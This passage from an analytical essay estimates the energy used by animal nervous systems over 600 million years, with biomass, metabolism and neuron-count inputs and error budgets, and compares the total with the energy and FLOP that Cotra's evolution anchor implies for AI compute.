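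On this evidence, 2 × 10²⁷ joules is closer to the bottom of the plausible range for Cotra's worms than to the middle. Most of the alternatives raise it by a factor of a few to a few hundred.

### Energy that does not go to computing

Dividing by 20 watts treats all of the brain's energy as computing energy, although neurons spend much of it on upkeep. *Non-signalling energy use in the developing rat brain* reports that researchers blocked the molecular pump that neurons need for signalling and found that about 45% of the brain's baseline energy goes to other tasks, such as maintaining the internal skeleton that gives a neuron its shape. Carlsmith cites rough estimates that put this non-signalling share at 40% for the whole brain and 25% for the grey matter of the cortex. *The restless brain* puts signalling at 60% to 80% of the total but warns about the basis for the estimate. On these estimates,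 the brain spends something like 11 to 16 of its 20 watts on signalling.

Part of that energy is used to carry signals rather than combine them. Carlsmith reports that action potentials, the electrical pulses that travel along a neuron's output fibre, use about 17% of the energy in grey matter. An early budget for the rat's cortex had put their share at 47%. *Synapses* explains that researchers had extrapolated the higher figure from the giant nerve fibres of squid, and later found that vertebrate fibres waste much less energy. The line between communication and computation also depends partly on definition, since a neuron's branches both carry and combine signals.

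If only a tenth of the brain's energy went to computation in the strict sense, its neurons would perform 5 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule of computing energy, ten times the usual figure. An engineer designing chips might want that number, but using it to convert evolution's total operations into joules would give an answer ten times too low. The animals also had to fuel upkeep and communication, so the right divisor is the brain's full 20 watts.

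Computers have similar overheads. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* reports that adding two 32-bit numbers may take about 20 femtojoules (2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules), while fetching them from memory can take roughly 64,000 times as much. A circuit that only did additions would perform 5 × 10¹³ operations per joule, the same figure assumed for the brain. No working computer comes close to this, and a fair comparison has to count all the energy used by both the brain and the computer.

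### The electricity for a rerun

A chip's FLOP/s per watt equals its operations per joule. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives up to 1.4 × 10¹² for Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, and up to 2.1 × 10¹² for Meta's MTIA, the most efficient chip at the time. These figures are for 16-bit arithmetic and exclude energy used by the rest of the data centre. According to Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use* (2026), less than half of an AI data centre's power reaches the chips, and cooling takes a significant share of the rest.

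Dividing the world's AI computing capacity by the power capacity of the data centres that house it gives a whole-system figure for the start of 2026. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports a computing capacity equivalent to more than 15 million H100s, or about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP/s at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the power capacity of AI data centres at about 30 gigawatts in late 2025, which gives 5 × 10¹¹ operations per joule. The figure for a single system, xAI's Colossus, is similar. It had 200,000 chips and needed about 300 megawatts in March 2025, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), so it could perform about 7 × 10¹¹ operations per joule if its chips were as fast as H100s.

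| Hardware | Operations per joule | Energy for 10⁴¹ FLOP (joules) | Multiple of the brain's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain, at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 5 × 10¹³ | 2 × 10²⁷ | 1 |
| MTIA, chip only | 2.1 × 10¹² | 5 × 10²⁸ | 24 |
| H100, chip only | 1.4 × 10¹² | 7 × 10²⁸ | 36 |
| AI data centres, start of 2026 | 5 × 10¹¹ | 2 × 10²⁹ | 100 |

Performing Cotra's 10⁴¹ FLOP would therefore take about 2 × 10²⁹ joules, or 6 × 10²² kilowatt-hours. All the AI data centres of early 2026, running at full capacity, would take about 210 billion years, or 15 times the age of the universe, to use that much energy. The actual energy use would be higher, because chips seldom reach their rated speed.

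Quoting the energy of a rerun as the energy evolution spent overstates it by a factor of 100 on these assumptions, and the factor depends on the chip's efficiency. In 2020 Carlsmith used the V100, an older Nvidia chip that performs about 3 × 10¹¹ operations per joule, less than a quarter of the H100's figure. If efficiency improves by 40% each year, the electricity needed for a rerun falls tenfold in about seven years. If that pace continued, in about 14 years a rerun would take no more energy than the derived 2 × 10²⁷ joules.

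The gap also depends on how detailed the simulation is. Shulman and Bostrom's corrected range of 3 × 10⁴¹ to 4 × 10⁵¹ FLOP would take between 6 × 10²⁹ and 8 × 10³⁹ joules of electricity on the data centres of early 2026. The 10²⁵ neurons in their estimate would have used the same metabolic energy whatever the level of detail.

Estimates for a single human brain vary just as widely. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, those data centres could match it with about 2,000 watts, a hundred times what the brain uses. Chiel and colleagues cite an estimate based on the energy used by the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in realistic biological detail. By that estimate, mimicking one human brain would take orders of magnitude more energy than the United States produces in a year.

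## The power used by the nervous systems alive today

An estimate in watts needs no assumption about how many operations a neuron performs. For each large group of animals, it is the product of three quantities:

*nervous power = mass of living animals × power per kilogram of body × share used by nervous tissue*

Biologists have measured the first two for many kinds of animal. The third is reasonably well known only for vertebrates, which make up less than half of the world's animal mass.

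### The mass of living animals

Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018), in *The biomass distribution on Earth*, combined hundreds of studies to estimate the mass of all life. They gave masses in carbon because water content varies between organisms. They estimated that animals contain about 2 billion tonnes of carbon, out of 550 billion for all life, though the true figure for animals could be five times higher or lower. According to *Quantifying the relationship between genetic diversity and population size*, Bar-On and colleagues assumed that carbon makes up 15% of an animal's fresh weight, so a tonne of carbon corresponds to about 6.7 tonnes of living animal.

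Most of this mass is in the sea. Marine arthropods, mainly crustaceans such as krill and copepods, contain about 1 billion tonnes of carbon, and fish contain about 0.7 billion. Humans contain 0.06 billion, about as much as a single species of Antarctic krill. Nematodes, which Cotra chose as the most typical animal, make up about 1% of the total mass. Energy use depends more on mass than on the number of animals, so crustaceans and fish matter more than nematodes in this estimate.

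### The share of energy that nervous tissue uses

The standard source, *Ratio of central nervous system to body metabolism in vertebrates* (Mink, Blumenschine and Adams, 1981), reports that most vertebrates spend 2% to 8% of their resting energy on the brain and spinal cord. Nobody had measured the consumption of a whole nervous system directly, so Mink and colleagues estimated it by multiplying the metabolic rate of brain and spinal cord tissue by the tissue's weight.

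The nervous system's share of the body's energy use hardly depends on whether an animal is warm-blooded. Mink and colleagues calculated an average of 4.8% for cold-blooded species and 5.5% for warm-blooded ones. Yet at 16 °C, a 20-gram field mouse needs nearly 60 times as much food as a frog of the same weight. As warm-blooded animals evolved to use more energy, their nervous systems' consumption apparently rose in proportion.

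The exceptions include all the primates in the sample, which used more than 10%, and horses, cows, pigs and chickens, which used 1.6% to 2.0%. A fin whale used only 0.5%. Mink and colleagues suspected that farmers had bred livestock for larger bodies without larger brains. The choice of species is a bigger weakness for a global estimate, because the sample of 42 included 28 mammals but only three fish and no invertebrates.

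*Evolution of neurometabolic frugality in harvester ants*, the source of the ant brain measurements above, covered 11 species. The brain used 6% of resting energy in the species with the largest workers and 38% in those with the smallest, so the vertebrate range may be too low for small insects. According to *Brain Size, Metabolism, and Social Evolution*, it is unclear whether theories about how brain metabolism varies with size apply to insects, since their neurons and brain structures may work differently. Measurements like those of the ants seem to be missing for worms and crustaceans.

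### Nematodes

In *Soil nematode abundance and functional group composition at a global scale*, van den Hoogen, Geisen and colleagues (2019) collected nematode counts from 6,759 soil samples and extrapolated them to the whole world using maps of climate, soil and vegetation. They estimated that the top 15 centimetres of soil contain 4.4 × 10²⁰ nematodes, a little under half of Cotra's 10²¹, and that these nematodes have a fresh weight of about 300 million tonnes and breathe out about 110 million tonnes of carbon a month during the growing season.

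The carbon amounts to about 9 × 10¹² moles of carbon dioxide a month. *Temperature Response of Metabolic Activity of an Antarctic Nematode* applies the rule that an animal gives off about 455 kilojoules of heat per mole of oxygen it uses. If the worms use one molecule of oxygen for each molecule of carbon dioxide they produce, the world's soil nematodes would release about 4 × 10¹⁸ joules a month, an average of 1.6 × 10¹² watts. This is about 5 watts per kilogram, or 3.6 nanowatts (billionths of a watt) for the average worm.

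Direct measurements are higher. For *Sub-nanowatt resolution direct calorimetry for probing real-time metabolic activity* (2020), Hur, Mittapally and colleagues placed single *C. elegans* worms in a thin glass tube inside three temperature-controlled copper shields and recorded how much each worm warmed the tube. A newly hatched larva gave off about 4 nanowatts and an adult about 100. The average heat output at rest was 52 watts per kilogram, ten times the rate for soil worms, and movement added only about 7%.

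Temperature probably explains much of the difference. Hur and colleagues worked at 25 °C, but nearly 40% of soil nematodes live in boreal forests and tundra. If worms respond to cold as vertebrates do, cooling them from 25 °C to 10 °C would reduce their metabolism to about a quarter. The lower rate therefore suits wild worms better. It applies to the growing season, so the yearly average should be lower still. However, some methods of extracting worms from soil miss more than half of them, which would make the estimated total too low.

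The share of a nematode's energy that its nervous system uses is the least certain input. According to *Repurposing the Killing Machine*, *C. elegans* has fewer than 1,000 body cells, so its 302 neurons would account for around 30% of its energy if all cells used the same amount. But most of these neurons are thin fibres 100 to 200 nanometres across, so they probably make up much less than 30% of the worm's tissue. A share of 5%, the vertebrate average, gives 8 × 10¹⁰ watts for the nervous systems of all soil nematodes. A range of 2% to 30% gives 3 × 10¹⁰ to 5 × 10¹¹ watts.

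At the human rate per neuron, the worm's neurons would need 70 nanowatts, 20 times what the average soil nematode uses for its entire body. This rules out the highest of the earlier alternatives to the figure derived from FLOP. Cotra's assumptions imply 0.2 nanowatts per worm, or about 6% of the average worm's metabolism, which is quite plausible.

### Insects and other land arthropods

Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues (2023), in *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods*, assembled about 7,000 measurements from some 500 sites. They estimate the total mass of terrestrial arthropods at 300 million tonnes dry (range 100 million to 500 million), or about a billion tonnes fresh. Termites make up about 40% of the mass in soil, while mites and springtails, despite their numbers, make up only about a fifth.

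The estimate for arthropods living above ground is much less certain. Researchers often sample trees by spraying insecticide into the branches and collecting what falls. This may miss caterpillars, which can stay attached by the tiny hooks on their feet. Rosenberg and colleagues estimated the total dry mass of these arthropods at about 50 million tonnes but thought it could be as high as 200 million.

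*The Natural Science Underlying Big History* gives the power use of insects as about 1 watt per kilogram of body and 5 watts per kilogram of brain. A billion tonnes of land arthropods would then use about 10¹² watts. If 10% of that goes to their nervous systems, those use 10¹¹ watts. Combining the low and high ends of the mass estimate with the nervous system's shares of power in harvester ants gives a range of 2 × 10¹⁰ to 6 × 10¹¹ watts.

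Ants provide a rough check on the choice of 10%. The blog Do the Math estimates that all ant brains together weigh about 2 million tonnes. At 5 watts per kilogram, they would use 10¹⁰ watts. Rosenberg and colleagues put the dry mass of soil ants at about 25 million tonnes, which is roughly 80 million tonnes of fresh mass. At 1 watt per kilogram, their bodies would use 8 × 10¹⁰ watts, with their brains accounting for about 12% of that.

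### Fish

Yu, Karbowski and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of temperature and glia in brain size enlargement*, fitted formulas to the resting metabolism of hundreds of cold-blooded vertebrates and, using the data of Mink and colleagues, to the share that goes to the nervous system. For an animal of mass *M* in grams at 16 °C, the formulas are:

*body power in watts = 0.000525 × M⁰·⁸¹*

*nervous share = 0.092 × M⁻⁰·¹⁰²*

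(A figure caption in the same paper prints the first coefficient as 0.00525. That would have a small fish's brain using more power per kilogram than a mouse's, so it is probably a misprint.)

A fish weighing 10 grams uses 0.0034 watts by the first formula, or 0.34 watts per kilogram, and about 7% of that goes to its nervous system. The world's fish weigh about 4.7 billion tonnes. If they all weighed 10 grams, their bodies would use 1.6 × 10¹² watts and their nervous systems 1.2 × 10¹¹ watts. The result depends on size, because small fish use more energy per kilogram and a larger share of it goes to the brain. Their nervous systems would use 2.3 × 10¹¹ watts if every fish weighed 1 gram, and 3 × 10¹⁰ watts if every fish weighed 1 kilogram.

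For fish, multiplying total brain mass by power per kilogram gives about half the result from the formulas. Do the Math estimates that fish brains have a total mass of 11 million tonnes, the same as human brains. The estimate assumes that each tenfold range of body size contains the same total mass of fish, and it attributes nearly two-thirds of the brain tissue to fish weighing 1 to 10 grams. At 5 watts per kilogram, the rate *The Natural Science Underlying Big History* gives for both lizard and insect brains, fish brains would use 5.5 × 10¹⁰ watts.

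The two methods give similar figures for the power used by a kilogram of fish brain but different figures for the total mass of fish brain. According to Yu and colleagues, fish in warm water have much larger brains for their size than fish in cold water. A 10-gram fish has a brain of about 0.014 grams in polar seas, 0.034 grams in temperate seas and 0.059 grams in the tropics. If all fish weighed 10 grams, their brains would weigh a total of 7 million tonnes if they all lived in polar seas, 16 million in temperate seas or 28 million in the tropics. The blog's figure of 11 million tonnes is consistent with a population living mostly in cool water.

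### Crustaceans and other marine invertebrates

Marine arthropods weigh about 6.7 billion tonnes, more than any other group of animals, and have the poorest data. Without measurements for crustaceans, the best available substitute is the formula for cold-blooded vertebrates. It gives 0.5 watts per kilogram for a 1-gram animal, about the size of a krill, and 2 watts per kilogram for a 1-milligram animal, closer to a copepod. At 1 watt per kilogram, marine arthropods would use about 7 × 10¹² watts. If their nervous systems also use 5% of the total, that comes to 3.3 × 10¹¹ watts.

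Each of these inputs could be several times too high or too low. The animals would use about a third as much energy in water at 5 °C as at 16 °C. If they were all the size of krill, lived at 5 °C and spent 2% of their energy on their nervous systems, the total would be about 3 × 10¹⁰ watts. If they were all the size of copepods, lived at 16 °C and spent 8%, it would be 10¹² watts.

Earthworms and other segmented worms contain about 0.2 billion tonnes of carbon, and so do molluscs. If these animals use 0.5 watts per kilogram of body mass and 5% of that goes to their nervous systems, the two groups add another 7 × 10¹⁰ watts. Corals and jellyfish have nerve cells but no brain, and leaving them out makes little difference to the total.

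### Mammals, birds and humans

Mammalian brains are the best measured. Herculano-Houzel found that a gram of mouse brain uses nearly three times as much glucose as a gram of human brain, because it contains three times as many neurons. At 15 watts per kilogram for human brain tissue, the rate for a mouse is about 43, and monkeys and baboons fall between 17 and 21. (*The Natural Science Underlying Big History* gives only 10 for mice, so its round figures for other animals may also be low.)

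Do the Math gives very approximate figures for total brain mass: 870,000 tonnes for domestic mammals, 110,000 for wild mammals and 130,000 for birds, including chickens. At 20 watts per kilogram, these brains use about 2 × 10¹⁰ watts in total, more than three-quarters of it in domestic mammals.

Eight billion human brains at 20 watts each use 1.6 × 10¹¹ watts. This is about seven times as much as the brains of all other mammals and birds combined, although livestock weigh more in total than people do. The blog's estimate of 11 million tonnes of human brain, at 15 watts per kilogram, gives about the same result. Herculano-Houzel's estimate of 25 watts per brain would raise the total to 2 × 10¹¹ watts.

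### The total

The table shows the multiplication for each group. The ranges combine the high and low inputs described above, so they are not confidence intervals.

| Group | Fresh mass (million tonnes) | Whole-body power (watts) | Nervous share | Nervous power (watts) | Range (watts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marine arthropods | 6,700 | 7 × 10¹² | 5% (assumed) | 3.3 × 10¹¹ | 3 × 10¹⁰ to 10¹² |
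| Humans | 400 | 8 × 10¹¹ | 20% | 1.6 × 10¹¹ | 1.6 × 10¹¹ to 2 × 10¹¹ |
| Fish | 4,700 | 1.6 × 10¹² | 7% | 1.2 × 10¹¹ | 3 × 10¹⁰ to 2.3 × 10¹¹ |
| Land arthropods | 1,000 | 10¹² | 10% (from ants) | 10¹¹ | 2 × 10¹⁰ to 6 × 10¹¹ |
| Soil nematodes | 300 | 1.6 × 10¹² | 5% (assumed) | 8 × 10¹⁰ | 3 × 10¹⁰ to 5 × 10¹¹ |
| Segmented worms and molluscs | 2,700 | 1.4 × 10¹² | 5% (assumed) | 7 × 10¹⁰ | 3 × 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ |
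| Other mammals and birds | 730 | from brain mass | from brain mass | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁰ to 3 × 10¹⁰ |

The nervous systems alive today use about 9 × 10¹¹ watts, or 7 × 10¹¹ without humans. The figure without humans would be about 1.5 × 10¹¹ watts if every input were at its low end and about 2.5 × 10¹² if all were at their high end. The estimates for different groups are unlikely to be all too low or all too high, so the true figure is probably well inside this range.

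Marine arthropods and fish account for about 60% of the power used by nonhuman nervous systems, and nematodes for about a tenth. Marine arthropods rank first, but this is uncertain because their estimate depends on a metabolic rate and a nervous-system share of metabolism taken from vertebrates. If their nervous systems use power near the low end of the estimated range, the nonhuman total falls to about 4 × 10¹¹ watts, and fish and land arthropods become the largest groups.

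Better data on the share of each animal's energy that its nervous system uses would narrow the range most. Measuring the oxygen consumption of a dissected brain, as researchers have done with ants, might also work for larger crustaceans. Nematodes are harder to measure because their neurons are small and run throughout the body. Hur and colleagues' instrument can detect changes of 0.27 nanowatts, and 5% of an adult worm's heat output is about 5 nanowatts. But the neurons' heat is difficult to separate from the heat of the rest of the body.

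### Power per neuron

The other way to estimate nervous power is to multiply the number of neurons by the power each one uses. This works well for mammals. Herculano-Houzel's rule is that a brain needs about 6 kilocalories a day for every billion neurons, which is 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ watts per neuron. Yu and colleagues found a similar value for warm-blooded animals in general, and less than a quarter as much for cold-blooded vertebrates. The neurons of smaller animals seem to use far less.

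| Animal | Power per neuron (watts) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Mammals | 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Herculano-Houzel, glucose use in six species |
| Warm-blooded vertebrates | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Yu and colleagues |
| Cold-blooded vertebrates | 5.6 × 10⁻¹¹ | Yu and colleagues |
| Honeybee | 6 × 10⁻¹² | a 1-milligram brain at 5 watts per kilogram |
| Average soil nematode | 6 × 10⁻¹³ | 5% of 3.6 nanowatts, shared by 302 neurons |

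The honeybee's value is a third of the earlier one, which assumed that bee brains use as much power per kilogram as human brains.

This method gives impossible results for fish. At the rate for cold-blooded vertebrates, the 4 × 10²² to 1.4 × 10²³ fish neurons counted by Eukaryote Writes Blog would use 2 × 10¹² to 8 × 10¹² watts, more than the estimated 1.6 × 10¹² watts that the entire bodies of all fish use. Even the 10²² neurons in Grilo's lower count would use a third of that total. The counts may be too high. A relation between brain mass and neuron number that Yu and colleagues fitted to seven cold-blooded species implies about 8 million neurons for a 10-gram fish, and so about 4 × 10²¹ for all fish of that size. But the relation is based on so few species that it could easily be wrong by a factor of several.

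The estimates for springtails also conflict. Rosenberg and colleagues' figures imply that the average springtail weighs about 22 micrograms when alive, so at 1 watt per kilogram it uses about 22 nanowatts. Its estimated 5,800 neurons would need about 36 nanowatts if each used as much power as a bee neuron. Either springtail neurons use less, or a body that small uses more than 1 watt per kilogram. Until someone measures this, total metabolism is a safer basis than neuron counts for estimating the power used by small animals' nervous systems, because a nervous system cannot use more power than the whole body.

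### Removing today's human brains

Human brains account for nearly a fifth of the power nervous systems use today, but they accounted for almost none of it through most of the past. Before agriculture they used less than 2 × 10⁸ watts, under a thousandth of what other animals' nervous systems use now. Assuming that human brains used today's 1.6 × 10¹¹ watts throughout the past 600 million years would add about 3 × 10²⁷ joules for people who never lived, which is more than the whole figure derived from Cotra's operation count.

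Livestock are also recent, but they matter much less because their brains use under 2 × 10¹⁰ watts and they partly replaced wild mammals. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that wild mammals had about six times their present mass before people hunted them and took over their habitats. Human activity has also reduced the mass of fish by about 0.1 billion tonnes of carbon, which at today's rates corresponds to about 2 × 10¹⁰ watts of nervous power. These changes roughly cancel out, so the figure to use for the past is still about 7 × 10¹¹ watts.

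## Extending the figure over 600 million years

The simplest way to estimate a historical total is to multiply the present rate by the length of time. At 7 × 10¹¹ watts, nonhuman nervous systems would have used 1.3 × 10²⁸ joules in 600 million years (1.9 × 10¹⁶ seconds). This assumes that animals have had neurons for that long, which is close enough to true, and that today's rate is a fair average for the whole period, which probably makes the total about twice as high as it should be.

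### When the first neurons appeared

Sponges and placozoans (tiny, flat sea animals) have no neurons, according to *Early transitions in the evolution of cognition*. Cnidarians, which include jellyfish and corals, have neurons that almost certainly share an origin with those of bilaterians, the large group that includes worms and people. If so, the first neurons are at least as old as the last common ancestor of those two groups. Comb jellies also have neurons, but biologists disagree about whether these arose separately, as *Molecular and electrophysiological properties underlying calcium signaling in muscle cells of ctenophores* explains.

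Cotra took her figure of 600 million years from timetree.org, an online resource for estimating when groups of organisms diverged. Such dates usually come from molecular clocks, which estimate when lineages split from the number of genetic differences between living species. Genes alone give only relative ages, so researchers also need fossils. The oldest definite fossil of a group sets a minimum age. A maximum is harder to set because researchers have to find a deposit that should have preserved the group but contains no trace of it.

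In *Ediacaran origin and Ediacaran-Cambrian diversification of Metazoa*, Carlisle, Yin and colleagues (2024) took their maximum ages from two Chinese deposits, Lantian (about 602 million years old) and Weng'an (about 587 million). Both preserve soft-bodied algae or microscopic organisms in fine detail, but neither contains a definite animal. From these limits, they estimated that the common ancestor of cnidarians and bilaterians lived 591 to 578 million years ago, and the first animals 613 to 593 million years ago. *Independent origins of spicules reconcile paleontological and molecular evidence* gives a similar date for the first animals, 617 to 606 million years ago.

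Lole Durbin, Anttila and colleagues (2026), in *Re-evaluating molecular clock maximum age calibrations revives pre-Ediacaran divergence estimates for animals*, tested this argument from absence on a younger deposit in Mongolia, the Kheseen Biota. It formed between about 550 and 526 million years ago, when animals certainly existed. Yet it contains no definite animals, even though it has many of the same microfossils as Weng'an, preserved just as finely. The lack of animals at Weng'an is therefore weak evidence that they had not yet evolved. When Lole Durbin and colleagues used older deposits to set the maximum age 240 million years earlier, the estimated date of the common ancestor of cnidarians and bilaterians moved back by 165 million years, to between 709 and 764 million years ago.

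The fossil record starts later, with the first definite animals about 574 million years ago. They include *Charnia*, which Carlisle and colleagues describe as having neither muscles nor a nervous system. A cnidarian follows at about 561 million years ago. Feng Tang, a geologist quoted by the University of Oxford (2026), called new finds from southwest China the most compelling evidence yet of diverse bilaterians before the Cambrian period, which began about 539 million years ago. *Metazoan diversification characterized by elevated rates of evolution during the middle Ediacaran* (Guo, Roper-Smith and colleagues, 2026) compares three timescales, the latest of which puts the first animals at 565 million years ago and the first bilaterians at 545 million. The date of 565 million is hard to accept if *Charnia* was an animal.

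*Moving and sensing without input and output* points out that the lineages may have split long before nervous systems evolved independently in several of them, so an early split doesn't prove that neurons are equally old. A fair range for the first neurons is therefore 545 to 764 million years ago.

Shulman and Bostrom assumed a billion years, and Cotra seems to have rounded her figure to the same number, which is outside this range. Some of the earliest molecular clocks, which assumed that genes change at a constant rate, dated the first animals to more than 900 million years ago. Later studies, with better calibrations and methods that let the rate vary, have produced younger dates. Even with a maximum age of 2.3 billion years, Lole Durbin and colleagues dated the cnidarian-bilaterian ancestor to only 764 million years ago, give or take 75 million.

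The dispute over when neurons arose has little effect on the energy total. If neurons are 764 million years old, the animals that had them survived two severe glaciations between about 717 and 635 million years ago. Carlisle and colleagues note that few places then had ice thin enough for photosynthesis, so these animals were probably rare and small. If they used 1% of the power that nervous systems use today, the extra 164 million years would add less than 1% to the total.

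### Whether today's animals are a fair average

No one has a record of how much nervous tissue existed in the past, and the closest substitute is a record of shells. For *Macroevolutionary coupling of marine biomass and biodiversity across the Phanerozoic* (2025), Pulkit Singh and colleagues compiled measurements of 7,749 samples of marine limestone from the past 541 million years. They recorded how much of each sample consisted of the shells of animals, algae and single-celled organisms. According to Stanford University (2025), palaeontologists had tracked the diversity of life through time since 1860, but never its mass.

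The shell content rose over the long run, and the pattern held across latitudes, water depths and types of setting. The Brighter Side of News' *540 million years of ocean life measured in landmark global study* reports that the shell content fell to 3% after the mass extinction 250 million years ago and has exceeded 40% in the past 66 million years. These percentages can't be converted directly into animal mass because they include algae and largely miss krill, copepods and worms, which leave few remains in limestone but account for much of the power nervous systems use today.

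Other evidence also suggests growth. *The influence of the biological pump on ocean chemistry* cites case studies of snails, bivalves and brachiopods that imply a more than tenfold rise in animal metabolism over the same period. Bambach (1993) inferred from the spread of specialised predators that the food supply had grown all the way down to the algae, since predators depend on a large mass of prey, which depends on a larger mass of food.

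Primary production, the chemical energy that plants, algae and microbes fix, offers a rough check because it feeds nearly all animals. *Variations in climate habitability parameters and their effect on Earth's biosphere* uses it as a stand-in for the mass of life. Reconstructions of oxygen levels suggest that the sea was less productive early in this period. *The coupling of Phanerozoic continental weathering and marine phosphorus cycle* puts atmospheric oxygen at perhaps 10% to 40% of its present level in the early Cambrian, rising to the modern level by about 250 million years ago. In models of ocean chemistry, marine production stays well below today's until oxygen reaches about 40% of its present level.

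The history of production on land is less clear. Gurung (2022) explains that simple models leave out the effect of water supply on plants, while detailed ones are built for particular periods and are hard to extend over hundreds of millions of years. Still, the evidence from the sea is enough to show that today's animals are probably a poor average for the whole period, and that the error from using them is largest in its first half.

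Suppose the nervous power of sea animals grew tenfold over the past 540 million years, by the same percentage each year. For growth by a factor *r*, the average level is

*average ÷ present level = (1 − 1/r) ÷ ln r*

Tenfold growth in power multiplies the total by 0.39, and hundredfold growth multiplies it by 0.21. Even a very large rise therefore reduces the total by a factor of only about 2.5 to 5, because the recent past, when power was high, makes up so much of the period.

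Land animals need a separate calculation, since there were none for the first part of the period. The oldest nematode fossils come from the Rhynie Chert, a land deposit in Scotland about 407 million years old. A start date of 400 million years ago for soil nematodes and land arthropods is a reasonable simplification. The table combines this date with the assumed growth in the sea. It counts all segmented worms as sea animals, although earthworms live on land.

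| Animals | Power today (watts) | Period (million years ago) | Average level compared with today | Energy (joules) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea animals, early | 5.2 × 10¹¹ | 600 to 540 | 10% | 1 × 10²⁶ |
| Sea animals, later | 5.2 × 10¹¹ | 540 to 0 | 39% | 3.5 × 10²⁷ |
| Land arthropods and soil nematodes | 1.8 × 10¹¹ | 400 to 0 | 100% | 2.3 × 10²⁷ |
| Mammals and birds, except humans | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 200 to 0 | 100% | 1.3 × 10²⁶ |
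| Total | | | | 6 × 10²⁷ |

The total is about 45% of the 1.3 × 10²⁸ joules that simple multiplication gives. It averages about 3 × 10¹¹ watts over the 600 million years, roughly twice what the brains of all the people alive today use.

Most of the other changes are too small to matter. Soils and insects took time to spread, but if the land groups grew steadily to their present level over their first 100 million years, the total would fall by only about 5%. If each of the five largest mass extinctions had cut nervous power by 90% for 10 million years, the loss would be equivalent to 45 million years of nervous power out of 540 million, or 8%.

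Warm-blooded animals have large brains for their size, but there are too few of them to change the total much. Mammals and birds would contribute about 2% of it even if their brains had used as much power as they do today for 200 million years. Eight billion human brains running for 10,000 years would add less than 0.001%.

Cotra's least testable assumption is that the number of the smallest animals stayed roughly constant. Soil nematodes cannot have been numerous before there were soils, but marine ones might have been. Lole Durbin and colleagues note that nematodes are abundant in oxygen-poor parts of the modern ocean, where conditions resemble those that early animals faced. Marine nematodes have such a poor fossil record that a large early population could have left no trace.

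### An error budget for the energy

The historical total is the product of five inputs:

*energy = animal mass × power per kilogram × nervous share × duration × change through time*

The last input is the average nervous power over the period divided by today's. The table gives a range for each input, set by judgement and meant to have about a 90% chance of containing the true value. The last column expresses the range as orders of magnitude on either side of the central value, so ±0.3 means a factor of two.

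| Input | Central value | Approximate range | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 600 million years | 545 million to 764 million | ±0.1 |
| Mass of nonhuman animals today | 16 billion tonnes | 3 billion to 80 billion | ±0.7 |
| Power per kilogram of body | 0.8 watts | 0.4 to 1.6 | ±0.3 |
| Nervous share | 5.5% | 2% to 14% | ±0.4 |
| Change through time | 0.45 | 0.2 to 1 | ±0.35 |

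The range for mass is the fivefold uncertainty that Bar-On and colleagues gave for animals as a whole. The upper end of the range for change through time is calculated as if nervous power had always been at today's level, and the lower end as if it had grown a hundredfold in the sea and tenfold on land.

If the errors are independent, some will be too high and others too low, so they partly cancel. The combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares:

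*√(0.1² + 0.7² + 0.3² + 0.4² + 0.35²) = 0.93*

This is a factor of about 8.6 in either direction. The central estimate is therefore 6 × 10²⁷ joules, or 1.7 × 10²¹ kilowatt-hours, with an interval of 7 × 10²⁶ to 5 × 10²⁸ joules. The 2 × 10²⁷ joules derived from Cotra's operation count falls inside the interval.

Uncertainty in animal mass contributes more than half of the squared error in the historical total. The range for present-day nervous power, 1.5 × 10¹¹ to 2.5 × 10¹² watts, was narrower because it was calculated with fixed masses for sea animals, so the nervous share was its most uncertain input. If biologists knew the total animal mass exactly, the uncertainty in the historical total would shrink from a factor of 8.6 to a factor of about 4.

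Some of the errors are probably linked. Small animals use more energy per kilogram, and their nervous systems often take a larger share of it. If copepods make up more of the sea's animal mass than the estimate assumes, its figures for both are too low. If these two errors always went in the same direction, the combined error would rise to a factor of about 11, and the interval would be 5 × 10²⁶ to 7 × 10²⁸ joules.

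Other links narrow the interval. All animals share a limited supply of food, so if their total mass were greater, they would probably have to use less energy per kilogram. Duration and change through time also offset each other, since an earlier start adds years in which animals used very little power, which lowers the average. The factor of 8.6 is a reasonable compromise.

### The same budget in FLOP

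The total in FLOP needs fewer inputs, because a count of neurons replaces mass, metabolism and nervous share:

*FLOP = neurons alive × FLOP/s per neuron × duration × change through time*

The later censuses suggest that about 5 × 10²³ neurons are alive today, though this is perhaps off by a factor of three either way. The energy budget's values for duration and change through time can be reused here, although the number of neurons may not have changed in proportion to the power they use.

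The number of operations per neuron is the hardest input to estimate. The budget below uses 33 FLOP/s per neuron, the value implied by Cotra's figure for a nematode. For the average neuron, it applies the same uncertainty as Carlsmith's range for the human brain, two orders of magnitude in either direction.

| Input | Central value | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons alive today | 5 × 10²³ | ±0.5 |
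| FLOP/s per neuron | 33 | ±2 |
| Duration | 600 million years | ±0.1 |
| Change through time | 0.45 | ±0.35 |
| Total | 1.4 × 10⁴¹ FLOP | ±2.1 |

The interval runs from about 10³⁹ to 2 × 10⁴³ FLOP, a ratio of about 15,000, compared with about 75 for the energy. Uncertainty in the FLOP/s per neuron contributes over 90% of the squared error. Without that uncertainty, the remaining errors would combine to a factor of about 4, and the total in FLOP would be more certain than the total in joules.

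The errors in this budget are not fully independent either. If tiny worms make up more of the world's neurons than the censuses suggest, the average neuron has fewer synapses and probably performs fewer operations, and the reverse is true if fish make up more. But this dependence could change the interval only slightly, because the range for operations per neuron is much wider than the other ranges.

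Even this interval covers only the computing needed to do what a brain does. If the computer also had to simulate the biology, the total would vary by about ten orders of magnitude depending on the neuron model, as it does for the worms alone in Cotra's estimate.

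## Ceilings set by the energy available to life

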